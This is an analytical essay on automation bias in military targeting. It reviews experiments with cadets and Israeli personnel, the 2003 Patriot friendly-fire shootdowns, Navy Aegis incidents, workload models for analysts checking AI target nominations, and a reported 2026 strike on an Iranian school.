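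The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. If half of the advice was right, the cadets "rejected" right advice in 229 of about 258 rounds, or 89%, and the public did so in 90%. These rates are surprisingly high for a measure of distrust, probably because Kahn and colleagues counted everyone who kept their first answer, including people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. They acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The measure therefore gives little support to their conclusion that people were far more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice.

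It also can't show whether the cadets rejected good advice along with bad, as Analyst B did in the earlier example. A rough calculation suggests they did not. Cadets scored 77% in practice. If their first answers in the test were equally accurate, about 59 of those 258 answers were wrong, and the cadets corrected about 29 of them, or half. The public scored 52% in practice and, on the same assumption, corrected only about a fifth of their mistakes. These estimates could be well off, because they depend on how the advice was split between right and wrong and on how accurate people really were in the test.

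### Did military education make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in warfighting, high-stakes decisions and AI probably made the cadets better at using advice, though they say they cannot prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), is less cautious. The experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so it shows that cadets differ from the public but not why.

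The cadets' responses to the descriptions of the adviser give some support to the researchers' view. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been "extensively tested" as when it was still undergoing testing, while the public responded about equally to both. Cadets also made little distinction between AI and human advisers. This fits West Point's aim of teaching cadets to base confidence in a system on evidence about its performance. In the experiment, however, the well-tested adviser was just as likely to be wrong, so the description did not help cadets decide which advice to follow. Analysts could similarly let a bad nomination through because they know the software passed its acceptance tests.

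The gap in practice scores between the cadets and the public is a bigger problem. The public averaged 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, even though they had no time limit and got feedback after every round. Many had apparently not learned the task or were not trying. Someone who is guessing has no reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's, so it would be odd to blame automation bias when they switch. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice mainly because they could tell the aircraft apart.

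The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are too few to measure ability well. Somebody guessing would get at least four right nearly 20% of the time. The adjustment also can't account for how hard people tried during the test, which Ziadeh and Knoche suspect matters a lot in such studies. The cadets had a small incentive, bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total, and they could expect to use such systems in their careers.

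If education about AI explained the difference, people who knew more about AI should have made fewer errors. Cadets did score nearly twice as high on the researchers' index of AI knowledge. But in the adjusted analysis, neither background in AI nor attitudes to it reliably predicted whether people followed wrong advice, while being a cadet still did. This counts against AI education as the main explanation, although the measure was crude and used just two quiz questions to test knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn had found in the full public survey that automation bias rises and then levels off as people learn more about AI, and a linear analysis could miss such a curve.

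The groups differed in other ways too. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but three more years of living with AI may still have changed how people respond to its advice. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public, and they attended one selective American institution, while the public came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

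Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would test military education better, and randomly assigning some cadets to a course on AI would be better still. Horowitz told Defense One only that such training "could be effective", and added that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the average military.

The experiment also favoured people who stick to their first answer. The advice was wrong half the time on a two-way choice, so it contained no information, and anyone who could recognise the aircraft did best by ignoring it. Cadets were more reluctant to change their answers, however the adviser was described. With software that is right 95% of the time, the same reluctance could lead analysts to reject many good nominations.

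### Shoot or hold fire

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian experiment in which officer cadets imagined operating a remote-controlled gun that protected soldiers 500 metres away. In each video clip, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. The cadets could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had a correct or incorrect text label like those produced by image-recognition software, and others had no label.

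In the first round, 54 cadets watched 12 clips each, and the labels had no significant effect on whether they made the correct decision. The researchers suspected the footage was so clear that nobody needed the labels. They darkened and blurred it and tested another 27 cadets, but again found no significant effect.

The cadets made mistakes of their own. In one series of clips, they were less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so their errors leaned towards shooting someone harmless. Correct labels did not reliably prevent those errors. The lack of harm from wrong labels is comforting, but this result should be equally disappointing to an army that buys such software to protect civilians.

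These results agree with Skitka's finding that the bias disappeared when students saw the computer's report and the contrary gauges side by side. The cadets saw the label and the object on the same screen, and they had to look at the video to aim at the person in it. They had also just heard a briefing that covered the limits of AI-assisted target recognition. But with only 27 people in the blurred round, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

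Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit their conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. It may therefore apply to an analyst who already has clear imagery of a parked vehicle, but it is much less relevant to a nomination based on indirect evidence, such as the nomination of the food wholesaler's warehouse.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

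*Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, 2026), the largest military study, tested how a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting affected decisions to strike. Its abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", the opposite of the automation bias usually feared.

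*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports on a study in which participants judged intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts about possible targets. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The gap was especially wide when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeatedly assumed that soldiers will rubber-stamp an AI's targets, and that this repetition risks turning the assumption into conventional wisdom without evidence.

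Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions an effect of rank, role or experience, so the study gives no reason to think a veteran would respond differently from a recruit. The only hint about rank comes from a survey of attitudes. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions, varying features such as the systems' purpose, precision and oversight. Trust differed by rank only to a limited degree. But the officers were all fairly senior, and their stated trust may not predict their behaviour, as the airline pilots showed.

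The Israeli result is good evidence against one explanation of automation bias, that soldiers defer to a computer because they think it is more objective than a person. The cadets' similar treatment of human and AI advisers also counts against this explanation. Neither result shows that the participants would have caught the software's mistakes.

The published summaries describe a comparison of trust in human and machine sources, not a count of mistakes caught and missed. Officers can trust software less than human analysts and still approve most of its errors. Suppose they approve 90% of strikes proposed by analysts and 75% of those proposed by software, and cannot tell good proposals from bad in either case. They would still approve three-quarters of the software's wrong proposals. To measure resistance to error, researchers need cases in which the machine is known to be wrong and participants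 have evidence they could use to discover it.

The word "aversion" also suggests that the participants were being unreasonable, but whether they were depends on how accurate the software is. If it makes more mistakes than human analysts, or mistakes that are harder to detect, officers should demand more evidence before approving its targets, especially when many civilians might die. If it is more accurate, the same caution could lead them to prefer worse intelligence because a person supplied it.

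Distrust of machines does not always protect civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgment.

Which mistake people fear more may help explain the difference between these cases. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to follow the AI when acting would cause visible harm. For the pilots in the fire simulation, the mistake to fear was doing nothing. An analyst might therefore doubt a target nomination in a crowded district but accept one for a rocket launcher that seems about to fire. Nobody has tested this directly by giving military personnel the same software and evidence and varying only which mistake looked worse.

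### Can a survey rule out bias in real use?

The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the Israeli project as an experimental survey with simulated scenarios. A survey can show how people respond to the idea of AI advice, and a realistic replica makes their answers more believable. However, a survey leaves out the competing tasks and the long run of correct advice that lead to complacency, so participants who give each strike their full attention have no occasion to become complacent.

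Participants also know that researchers are studying their judgment, and few would want to appear careless about civilian deaths. On duty, an officer may have to explain to a superior why a strike did not happen. Disputed reports of hasty approvals in Gaza describe behaviour quite unlike what the survey found. Both could be true, because an officer who expresses distrust of AI in a survey may still come to rely on it after months of use.

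The survey's finding of no bias still deserves attention. Soldiers who initially have some distrust of a new system may check it more carefully and discover its weaknesses sooner. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations and wants researchers to find out when reliance on AI rises and falls. Repeating the survey with the same people after they had used a targeting system for several months would show whether their distrust had lasted.

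### How well do these participants represent analysts?

The American and Australian cadets had military training but little domain expertise. The cadets at West Point had learned the three features of the aircraft only minutes before the test, whereas an imagery analyst may have spent years learning what military equipment looks like. The cadets and the public were therefore both beginners, although one group was much better at the task. Comparing them does not show whether expertise would have protected either group from automation bias, and Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and mid- to late-career officers.

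The West Point cadets, like the intensive-care doctors, also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas software that nominates targets shows analysts its answer first. The cadets might have given more wrong answers if they had seen the AI's label first. The experiment also could not measure omission errors, such as an analyst's failure to look for a clinic that the software has not flagged, because every cadet had to identify every aircraft.

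The Israeli participants were tested in more realistic conditions, because they judged possible strikes through a replica of a system in use. But "military personnel" is a much broader category than targeting analysts, and approving a strike is a different job from developing the target. The approving officer usually accepts the identification already made. Reluctance to approve strikes with heavy collateral damage would not prevent a strike on a wrongly identified warehouse on the edge of town if estimated civilian harm was low.

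Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, says that the extent of automation bias in units under combat stress is still unknown. In the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, he argues that the Army should study it at its combat training centres and vary conditions such as fatigue and the pace of operations. In such an exercise, researchers could give trained and untrained analysts the same queue of mostly correct target nominations, plant some false ones, and let the analysts open the source evidence.

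## What did the Patriot shootdowns teach about crew training?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and its trained crews shot them down, killing three airmen. Patriot's radar and computer track objects in the sky and classify them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless an operator stops it. US crews engaged 11 objects in the campaign, of which nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were the friendly aircraft.

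### The Tornado crew's silent transponder

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew shot down an RAF Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The crew's display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew sent a signal asking the object to identify itself, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

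The Patriot crew did check the computer's classification, using "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded signal to an aircraft and listens for a coded reply. The Tornado did not reply, and its IFF had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. But the Patriot computer had also used the lack of a reply as one of the signs that an object was hostile, so the crew's check largely repeated what the computer had already done. An analyst who checks a nomination by rereading the phone signal behind it makes the same mistake.

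The crew could not easily get better evidence. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The codes might not have helped anyway, because the British inquiry thought the Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Waiting was probably their best option, though it could have killed them if the missile had been real. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

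Accounts disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The crew might have had time for a radio call in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

### The F/A-18 and the second look

After the Tornado's loss, some units put their launchers on standby so that someone could check a target again before firing. This precaution failed on 2 April. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic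 mode, so the first available launcher fired an interceptor. Its seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found a Navy F/A-18 instead.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a US Central Command summary that gives a different account. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that the battery was the target. Each report made the other crews "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

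These accounts suggest different lessons. If Central Command is right, the operators treated agreement among three posts as confirmation, although all three used the same kind of system. If Hawley is right, the tactical director didn't know or had forgotten what his order would make the system do, which is more a lack of knowledge than too much trust. Both problems could have contributed.

An Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

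### Crews who did what they had learned

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the shootdowns had happened. He described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, a psychologist at the laboratory, led a team that read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. Hawley recounts in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) that Vane worried about "unwarranted trust in automation". The team agreed and named automation bias among the crews as one of two main causes. The other was that designers had automated whatever they could without working out whether people could do the supervision that remained.

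The team did not put most of the blame on the operators, who had learned from Patriot's culture to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Earlier trials had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training courses never included this information. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and after the 1991 Gulf War it had reduced its crews' training and experience. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, so some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

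The British inquiry described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but their training had not covered how to identify false alarms. Patriot is an unusual case in the evidence on automation bias because the training seems to have helped produce the bias, whereas most studies test whether training reduces it.

The assessment was not an experiment and had no comparison group of crews who had trained differently. Hawley had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, which makes his explanation more credible than one devised after the shootdowns but may also have made him readier to find the causes he expected. The 18% counts only objects that crews engaged. It leaves out any false tracks they recognised and ignored, so it does not measure how often they accepted a wrong identification.

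### Routine and adaptive expertise

The Army board criticised the crews' training for "rote drills". Hawley and Mares (2007) built on this criticism in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, distinguishing routine expertise from adaptive expertise. Routine expertise is the ability to carry out drills quickly and reliably when things are as they appear. Adaptive expertise is the ability to recognise that a situation does not fit the drill and stop to think it through.

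A crew with routine expertise sees the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, sends the IFF signal, gets no answer and fires, all in the right order and on time. With adaptive expertise, the crew might also notice that the "missile" is descending towards a friendly air base while aircraft are returning.

The distinction depends on how experts decide under time pressure. According to research that Hawley and Mares cite, experts rarely list and compare options. They recognise a familiar pattern, recall what worked before and quickly imagine whether it would work now. If every missile symbol in training has stood for a real missile, operators who recognise the symbol go straight to firing. Mosier similarly worries that experienced pilots read electronic displays by recognition when they need to check them step by step.

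The proposed training starts with ordinary scenarios, which a crew repeats until it handles them reliably. Instructors then introduce confusing scenarios that contain surprises. They retire each scenario after about three uses, because trainees start to recognise it and tailor their actions to it. After each exercise, an expert explains why the crew's decisions were right or wrong. Crew members train together and learn to back each other up, using methods from airline cockpits.

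Hawley and Mares warned against simply rehearsing the events of 2003, because the next surprise would be different. Crews should learn that the system is usually, but not always, right, without distrusting it altogether. The Berlin experiments give this warning some support, since students who had practised with one kind of failure were not much better at handling the other.

Hawley and Mares estimate that becoming an entry-level expert takes at least 5,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The Patriot battalion whose programme they examined expected soldiers to reach its highest certification within 270 days of arriving. Soldiers told the researchers that an earlier certificate, which made a crew eligible for duty, was really a "learner's permit". Israel took at least 31 months to fully certify a Patriot tactical control officer.

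But the 5,000 hours come from a general rule about complex skills, not from a trial with Patriot crews. Hawley and Mares compare how long Israel and the United States train people, but not how many mistakes those people make. Hawley's team later tried its approach on soldiers from a working Patriot unit. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley describes the results as positive but gives no figures and mentions no comparison group. The proposal is plausible, but nobody has shown how many shootdowns it would prevent.

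### What the Army changed

The Army made several changes that did not depend on making operators more expert. It added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent before the system fires, and it gave more people the opportunity to question an engagement. The Air Force, which directs Patriot units in joint operations, stopped letting them fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

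The Army also changed its training. By Hawley's account, it now accepts that the system can be wrong, rehearses incidents like those of 2003 and teaches operators how to query a classification. But it mostly added new material to the old courses without making them much longer, and it kept moving people to other jobs before they became proficient. It let units buy extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method that Hawley's team considered more important.

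An operational test in 2006 gave an early sign that better software was not enough. The Army had written new software to fix many of the faults that contributed to the shootdowns and had added a larger command post to oversee engagements. Hawley reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" and that many of the same human errors reappeared. The test unit had finished its training events without reaching the required performance, so the result is weak evidence of what good training would have achieved. The test also had technical problems, such as lost tracks and network failures.

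After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing said the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when operators faced unexpected events they had not trained for. This is consistent with crews having learned to recognise the old mistakes without becoming much better at recognising new ones.

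In *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014) found that the Army's air-defence school still built its courses around separate tasks. They named lack of expertise, fading skills and poor crew communication as continuing problems. They took that list from existing research, including Hawley's, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

The soldiers saw automation bias as a minor problem. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 people who operated Patriot, trained its crews or evaluated them, and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. Automation bias averaged 3.0 on a scale where 8 was the most harmful, second from the bottom. Not fully understanding how the system works ranked highest, at 6.9.

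This could mean that the Army had largely solved the problem, but people who trust a system too much are also unlikely to say so. The technical specialists among the soldiers ranked automation bias higher than the others did. The researchers suspected that people recognise the danger more as they learn more about the system, but the groups were too small to test this. The top-ranked problem also matters for automation bias, because an operator who does not know how the software classifies objects has little basis for doubting its classifications. The operators interviewed had an average of 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, compared with 13 for the trainers.

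### How much was training to blame?

US Central Command attributed the Tornado's loss mainly to its faulty IFF. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators found the Patriot crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors and counted firing doctrine and crew training together as one. The table lists some of the others, and its last column is an inference about what training might have achieved.

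| Factor in the Tornado's loss | What went wrong | What a better-trained crew might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so a descending jet could match them | Doubted the label, knowing which missiles Iraq was likely to have |
| IFF equipment | The Tornado did not reply, and the battery lacked the simpler codes | Treated silence as weak evidence |
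| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to protect a misclassified aircraft | Held fire, at some risk to themselves |
| Communications | The battery could not see the wider air picture | Called the neighbouring battery, if there was time |
| Airspace planning | The return route did not take account of the Patriot batteries | Nothing |

Training's contribution can't be neatly separated from the other factors. A working IFF would have prevented the shootdown regardless of the crew's training, and tighter software criteria probably would have too. McCarthy (2013) similarly argues in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that accidents in complex systems come from interactions between the parts and can happen even when no single part has failed.

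Some writers place far more of the blame on the machine. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the computer malfunction, which it attributes to a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the Tornado's loss, although other systems might have prevented it if they had worked. These arguments are convincing about the source of the false identification, but they do not establish whether a crew could have caught it, which also depended on training, time and evidence.

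The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, gave a broader explanation, identifying three shortfalls: IFF that performed very poorly, weak sharing of information between air-defence systems, and largely automatic operation that did not suit the war. Designers had built Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq its crews faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

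Suppose the Patriot system mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In 41,000 flights it would raise about four false alarms. If there were also 900 real missiles, fewer than 1% of alarms would be false, and a crew that trusted all of them would rarely be wrong. With nine real missiles, about 30% would be false. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the second crew has much more reason to doubt an alarm. Operators therefore need to know how common real threats are where they are fighting, as well as how often the system errs. Targeting analysts need the same information when they use software built for a war against an army with many launchers to search a town that has few.

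### The Navy's different approach

Like Patriot, the US Navy's Aegis system combines radar, computers and missiles to defend against air attack. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show that military services can use similar technology very differently, depending on their doctrine, training and certification. They conclude that these measures can reduce automation bias, although accidents can still happen when people are under stress.

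Much of the Navy's approach came out of the 1988 Vincennes incident, in which the ship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain fired. Teaching the crew to doubt the machine more would not have helped, because its data were correct. *Machine Failing* treats software development decisions as central to this case as well, so stress and poor judgment may not be the whole explanation.

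Hawley and Mares report that the Navy then spent more than ten years studying how its crews made decisions. It concluded that good decisions depend on understanding the situation, which requires deep technical and tactical knowledge. It also concluded that crews must learn to adapt and to work as a team. A crew that knows what the aircraft around it are doing is better placed both to reject a false missile track and to accept a correct reading that an airliner is climbing, so this approach favours neither trust nor distrust.

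It is hard to tell how much this training achieved, because the Navy's crews had other advantages. An Aegis ship has a whole combat information centre to run its engagements, while a Patriot battery had two people in a van. And on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at another.

Link 16, a network that forces use to share aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), watchstanders on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship's system listed the two jets as "unknown". Investigators blamed, among other things, an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the captain had lost track of the situation and his team could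 not help him regain it.

The Gettysburg's crew had also had too little practice with the forces around them. The ship had rejoined its carrier group only three days before the shootdown, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. Equipment mattered too, and the Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The shootdown shows that a service with a better reputation for training can repeat much of what went wrong with Patriot, though one case does not show that the Navy's training failed in general.

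### Seconds to decide, or days

Air-defence crews' mistakes are easier to understand than those of targeting analysts. A Patriot crew that doubts a real missile may die, whereas an analyst who doubts a real rocket store usually endangers only other people, if anyone. The Patriot crews also had between ten seconds and a minute to decide, with hardly any independent evidence, while an analyst in a deliberate operation may have days to look at other imagery or consult a trade register.

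Analysts therefore may not need the kind of expertise that lets a crew recognise a false alarm at a glance. If they have time, they can make up for a weak first impression by working through the evidence. They still have to recognise which nominations deserve that work, and adaptive expertise could help them do so. An analyst with only routine expertise might fill in every field of the warehouse's target folder correctly and cite a source for each. One with adaptive expertise might notice that night-time lorry traffic also fits a food wholesaler, and look for evidence of whether the warehouse is one.

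Targeting analysts are worse off than Patriot crews in one respect, because they rarely get feedback as clear as the Army got in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and several inquiries followed. Without such feedback, instructors have no incident to teach from, and a unit could keep certifying its analysts without discovering that they had learned to trust the software too much.

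## What do wartime tempo and workload do to checking?

An analyst in a planned campaign may have days before a strike but only minutes to review the file, because hundreds of other files are waiting. Decision-support systems can make this worse, since they produce nominations much faster than people can check them.

### How fast targeting has become

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which first tried Maven Smart System in August 2020, needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the trial did not go especially well, but that the system was central to the corps' targeting by 2022. Kahn and colleagues report that the corps cut the time needed by a factor of 100, though this may be the same staffing ratio restated.

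A staffing ratio measures output, not how long anyone spent checking a nomination or how many wrong ones got through. The 20 people may not have taken over all the checking that 2,000 had done. Many of the lost jobs may have been clerical, since such software spares staff from retyping data between systems.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed this kind of targeting on a large scale. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that AI tools could cut processes from hours or even days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Kahn and colleagues, relying on press reports, say information reached senior commanders in minutes.

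RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites claims in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, and judges the pace of precision strikes unprecedented in modern US history. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but nobody had to check each target that quickly, because many people work in parallel and a country that chooses when to start a war can prepare its opening targets months or years ahead. Even so, somebody had to confirm that a great many target files, some of them old, were still correct.

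### What ten analysts can check

In an invented example, ten analysts on an eight-hour shift receive 1,000 nominations, of which 50 are wrong. Together they have 4,800 minutes, or 4.8 minutes per nomination. A full check always finds any error but takes 20 minutes, so they can fully check only 240 nominations. Checking all 1,000 in the same shift would take 42 analysts.

The table compares four ways of using the shift. In the second, the analysts know about the problem with refrigerated lorries, which again account for 100 of the nominations and 30 of the 50 wrong ones.

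| What the analysts do | Wrong nominations found | Wrong nominations approved | Right nominations held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 240 at random and approve the rest | 12 | 38 | 0 |
| Check the lorries first, then 140 others at random, and approve the rest | 33 | 17 | 0 |
| Check 240 at random and approve the rest, after the queue doubles to 2,000 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Check 240 at random and approve nothing else | 12 | 0 | 722 |

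The analysts in the first row make no mistakes in the checks they do, but they still approve 38 wrong nominations because they are short of time. An investigator who looked only at those 38 might wrongly blame automation bias. Doubling the queue more than doubles the number of wrong nominations approved, even though the analysts are just as skilled and work just as hard.

A brief look at every file might catch more errors than a full check of a quarter of them. If analysts could spot half the faults by spending 4.8 minutes on each file, they would find 25 wrong nominations instead of 12. Spending less time on each file is therefore not always complacency. Whether brief checks work better depends on how quickly analysts can spot the faults, and they can spot a row of buses much sooner than a misattributed phone signal.

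### Other tasks and the clock

Analysts also have to handle briefings and messages. If these take up two hours of each analyst's shift, the team can check only 180 nominations and will find nine wrong ones on average. The real loss could be larger, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that competing tasks also encourage complacency.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Time pressure made pilots' diagnoses less accurate, but it did not make pathologists switch to the AI's wrong answers more often. This may be because the pathologists had all the evidence in a single image, while the pilots had to gather theirs from several places. If so, time pressure should do more harm in targeting than in pathology, since a proper targeting check often means finding evidence that is not yet on the screen.

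### A night without sleep

The Berlin group that ran the spacecraft experiments found that people checked more when they were tired. Thirty-two engineering students each worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The automated aid made 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions and then a false one. Half the students received the false diagnosis during the day and the other half at night.

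| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the false diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Opened the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis | 92% | 97% |
| Average time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

If lack of sleep made no difference, a gap of six students or more between the groups would arise by chance about one time in 27. The researchers think tired students knew they were likely to make mistakes and checked more carefully to make up for it. But at night the students also responded more slowly to a side task and found the work harder. Those with the more automated version of the aid also had more trouble at night when they had to go back to finding faults by hand.

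The experiment is a good reason not to assume that fatigue causes automation bias, but it is weak evidence about a targeting cell in the third week of a war. The students had lost only one night's sleep. They dealt with about one fault every six minutes and took around 20 seconds to check a diagnosis. The researchers suggest that the extra checking may occur mainly when the workload is fairly low and people need something to keep them awake. Tired analysts with a long queue could not spend longer on each file without leaving others unchecked.

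### Software that is nearly always right

Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with "constantly highly accurate" automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that greater accuracy makes the bias more likely. But the two kinds of automation differed in consistency as well as accuracy, so the comparison supports a narrower conclusion. People may stay alert when a system's accuracy varies, even if it is usually very accurate.

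A long run of correct advice can make some people check less, but not everyone. In the daytime part of the sleep experiment, all 16 students saw the same run of correct diagnoses before a false one. The seven who followed the false diagnosis had been checking less and less as the session went on, and when it came they opened only 61.5% of the readings they needed. The other nine had stayed careful throughout and opened all of them.

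More accurate software can be much safer overall even if analysts catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time and analysts catch 40% of its errors. Out of 1,000 nominations, 30 wrong nominations get through. If the software improves to 99% and the analysts relax and catch only 20% of its errors, 8 get through.

If the software's accuracy then fell to 80% without the analysts noticing, and they still caught only 20% of its errors, 160 wrong nominations would get through. An enemy would try to cause such a drop. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) cites accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real forces.

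Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, also describes an exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's security cameras. A person playing the target lowered their head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The system gave that camera's footage a low priority and missed them. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised the person's slightly uneven walk. The analyst's expertise corrected the software's mistake, but the analyst went back only because another sensor had suggested that the person had left. A busier analyst, or one without that second sensor, might never have looked.

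Training can teach analysts that an enemy will try to fool the software, and which signs to look for. But real errors are too rare to keep them alert, and training can't change that, although a command can plant test errors in the queue.

### Evidence that is hard to find

People are more likely to over-rely on a machine when its output is hard to verify, and in targeting it is often hard to verify because of where organisations keep their information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied how similar AI systems could help with ammunition supply and planning air missions, and found that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which individual units kept in slides and their own spreadsheets. If intelligence is scattered in the same way, an analyst who searches the system and finds nothing against a nomination may conclude that it is sound when nobody has loaded the evidence that would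 disprove it.

Something like this appears to have happened before the deadliest known targeting error of the Iran war. On the war's first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In September 2026, a fact-finding mission of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike. The mission concluded that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

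According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission ruled out a stray missile and found that the school building was the intended point of impact. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's conclusion that the US had acted with "recklessness". The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. US officials had not answered the mission's requests for information, so it reached its conclusions without their account of how they chose the target.

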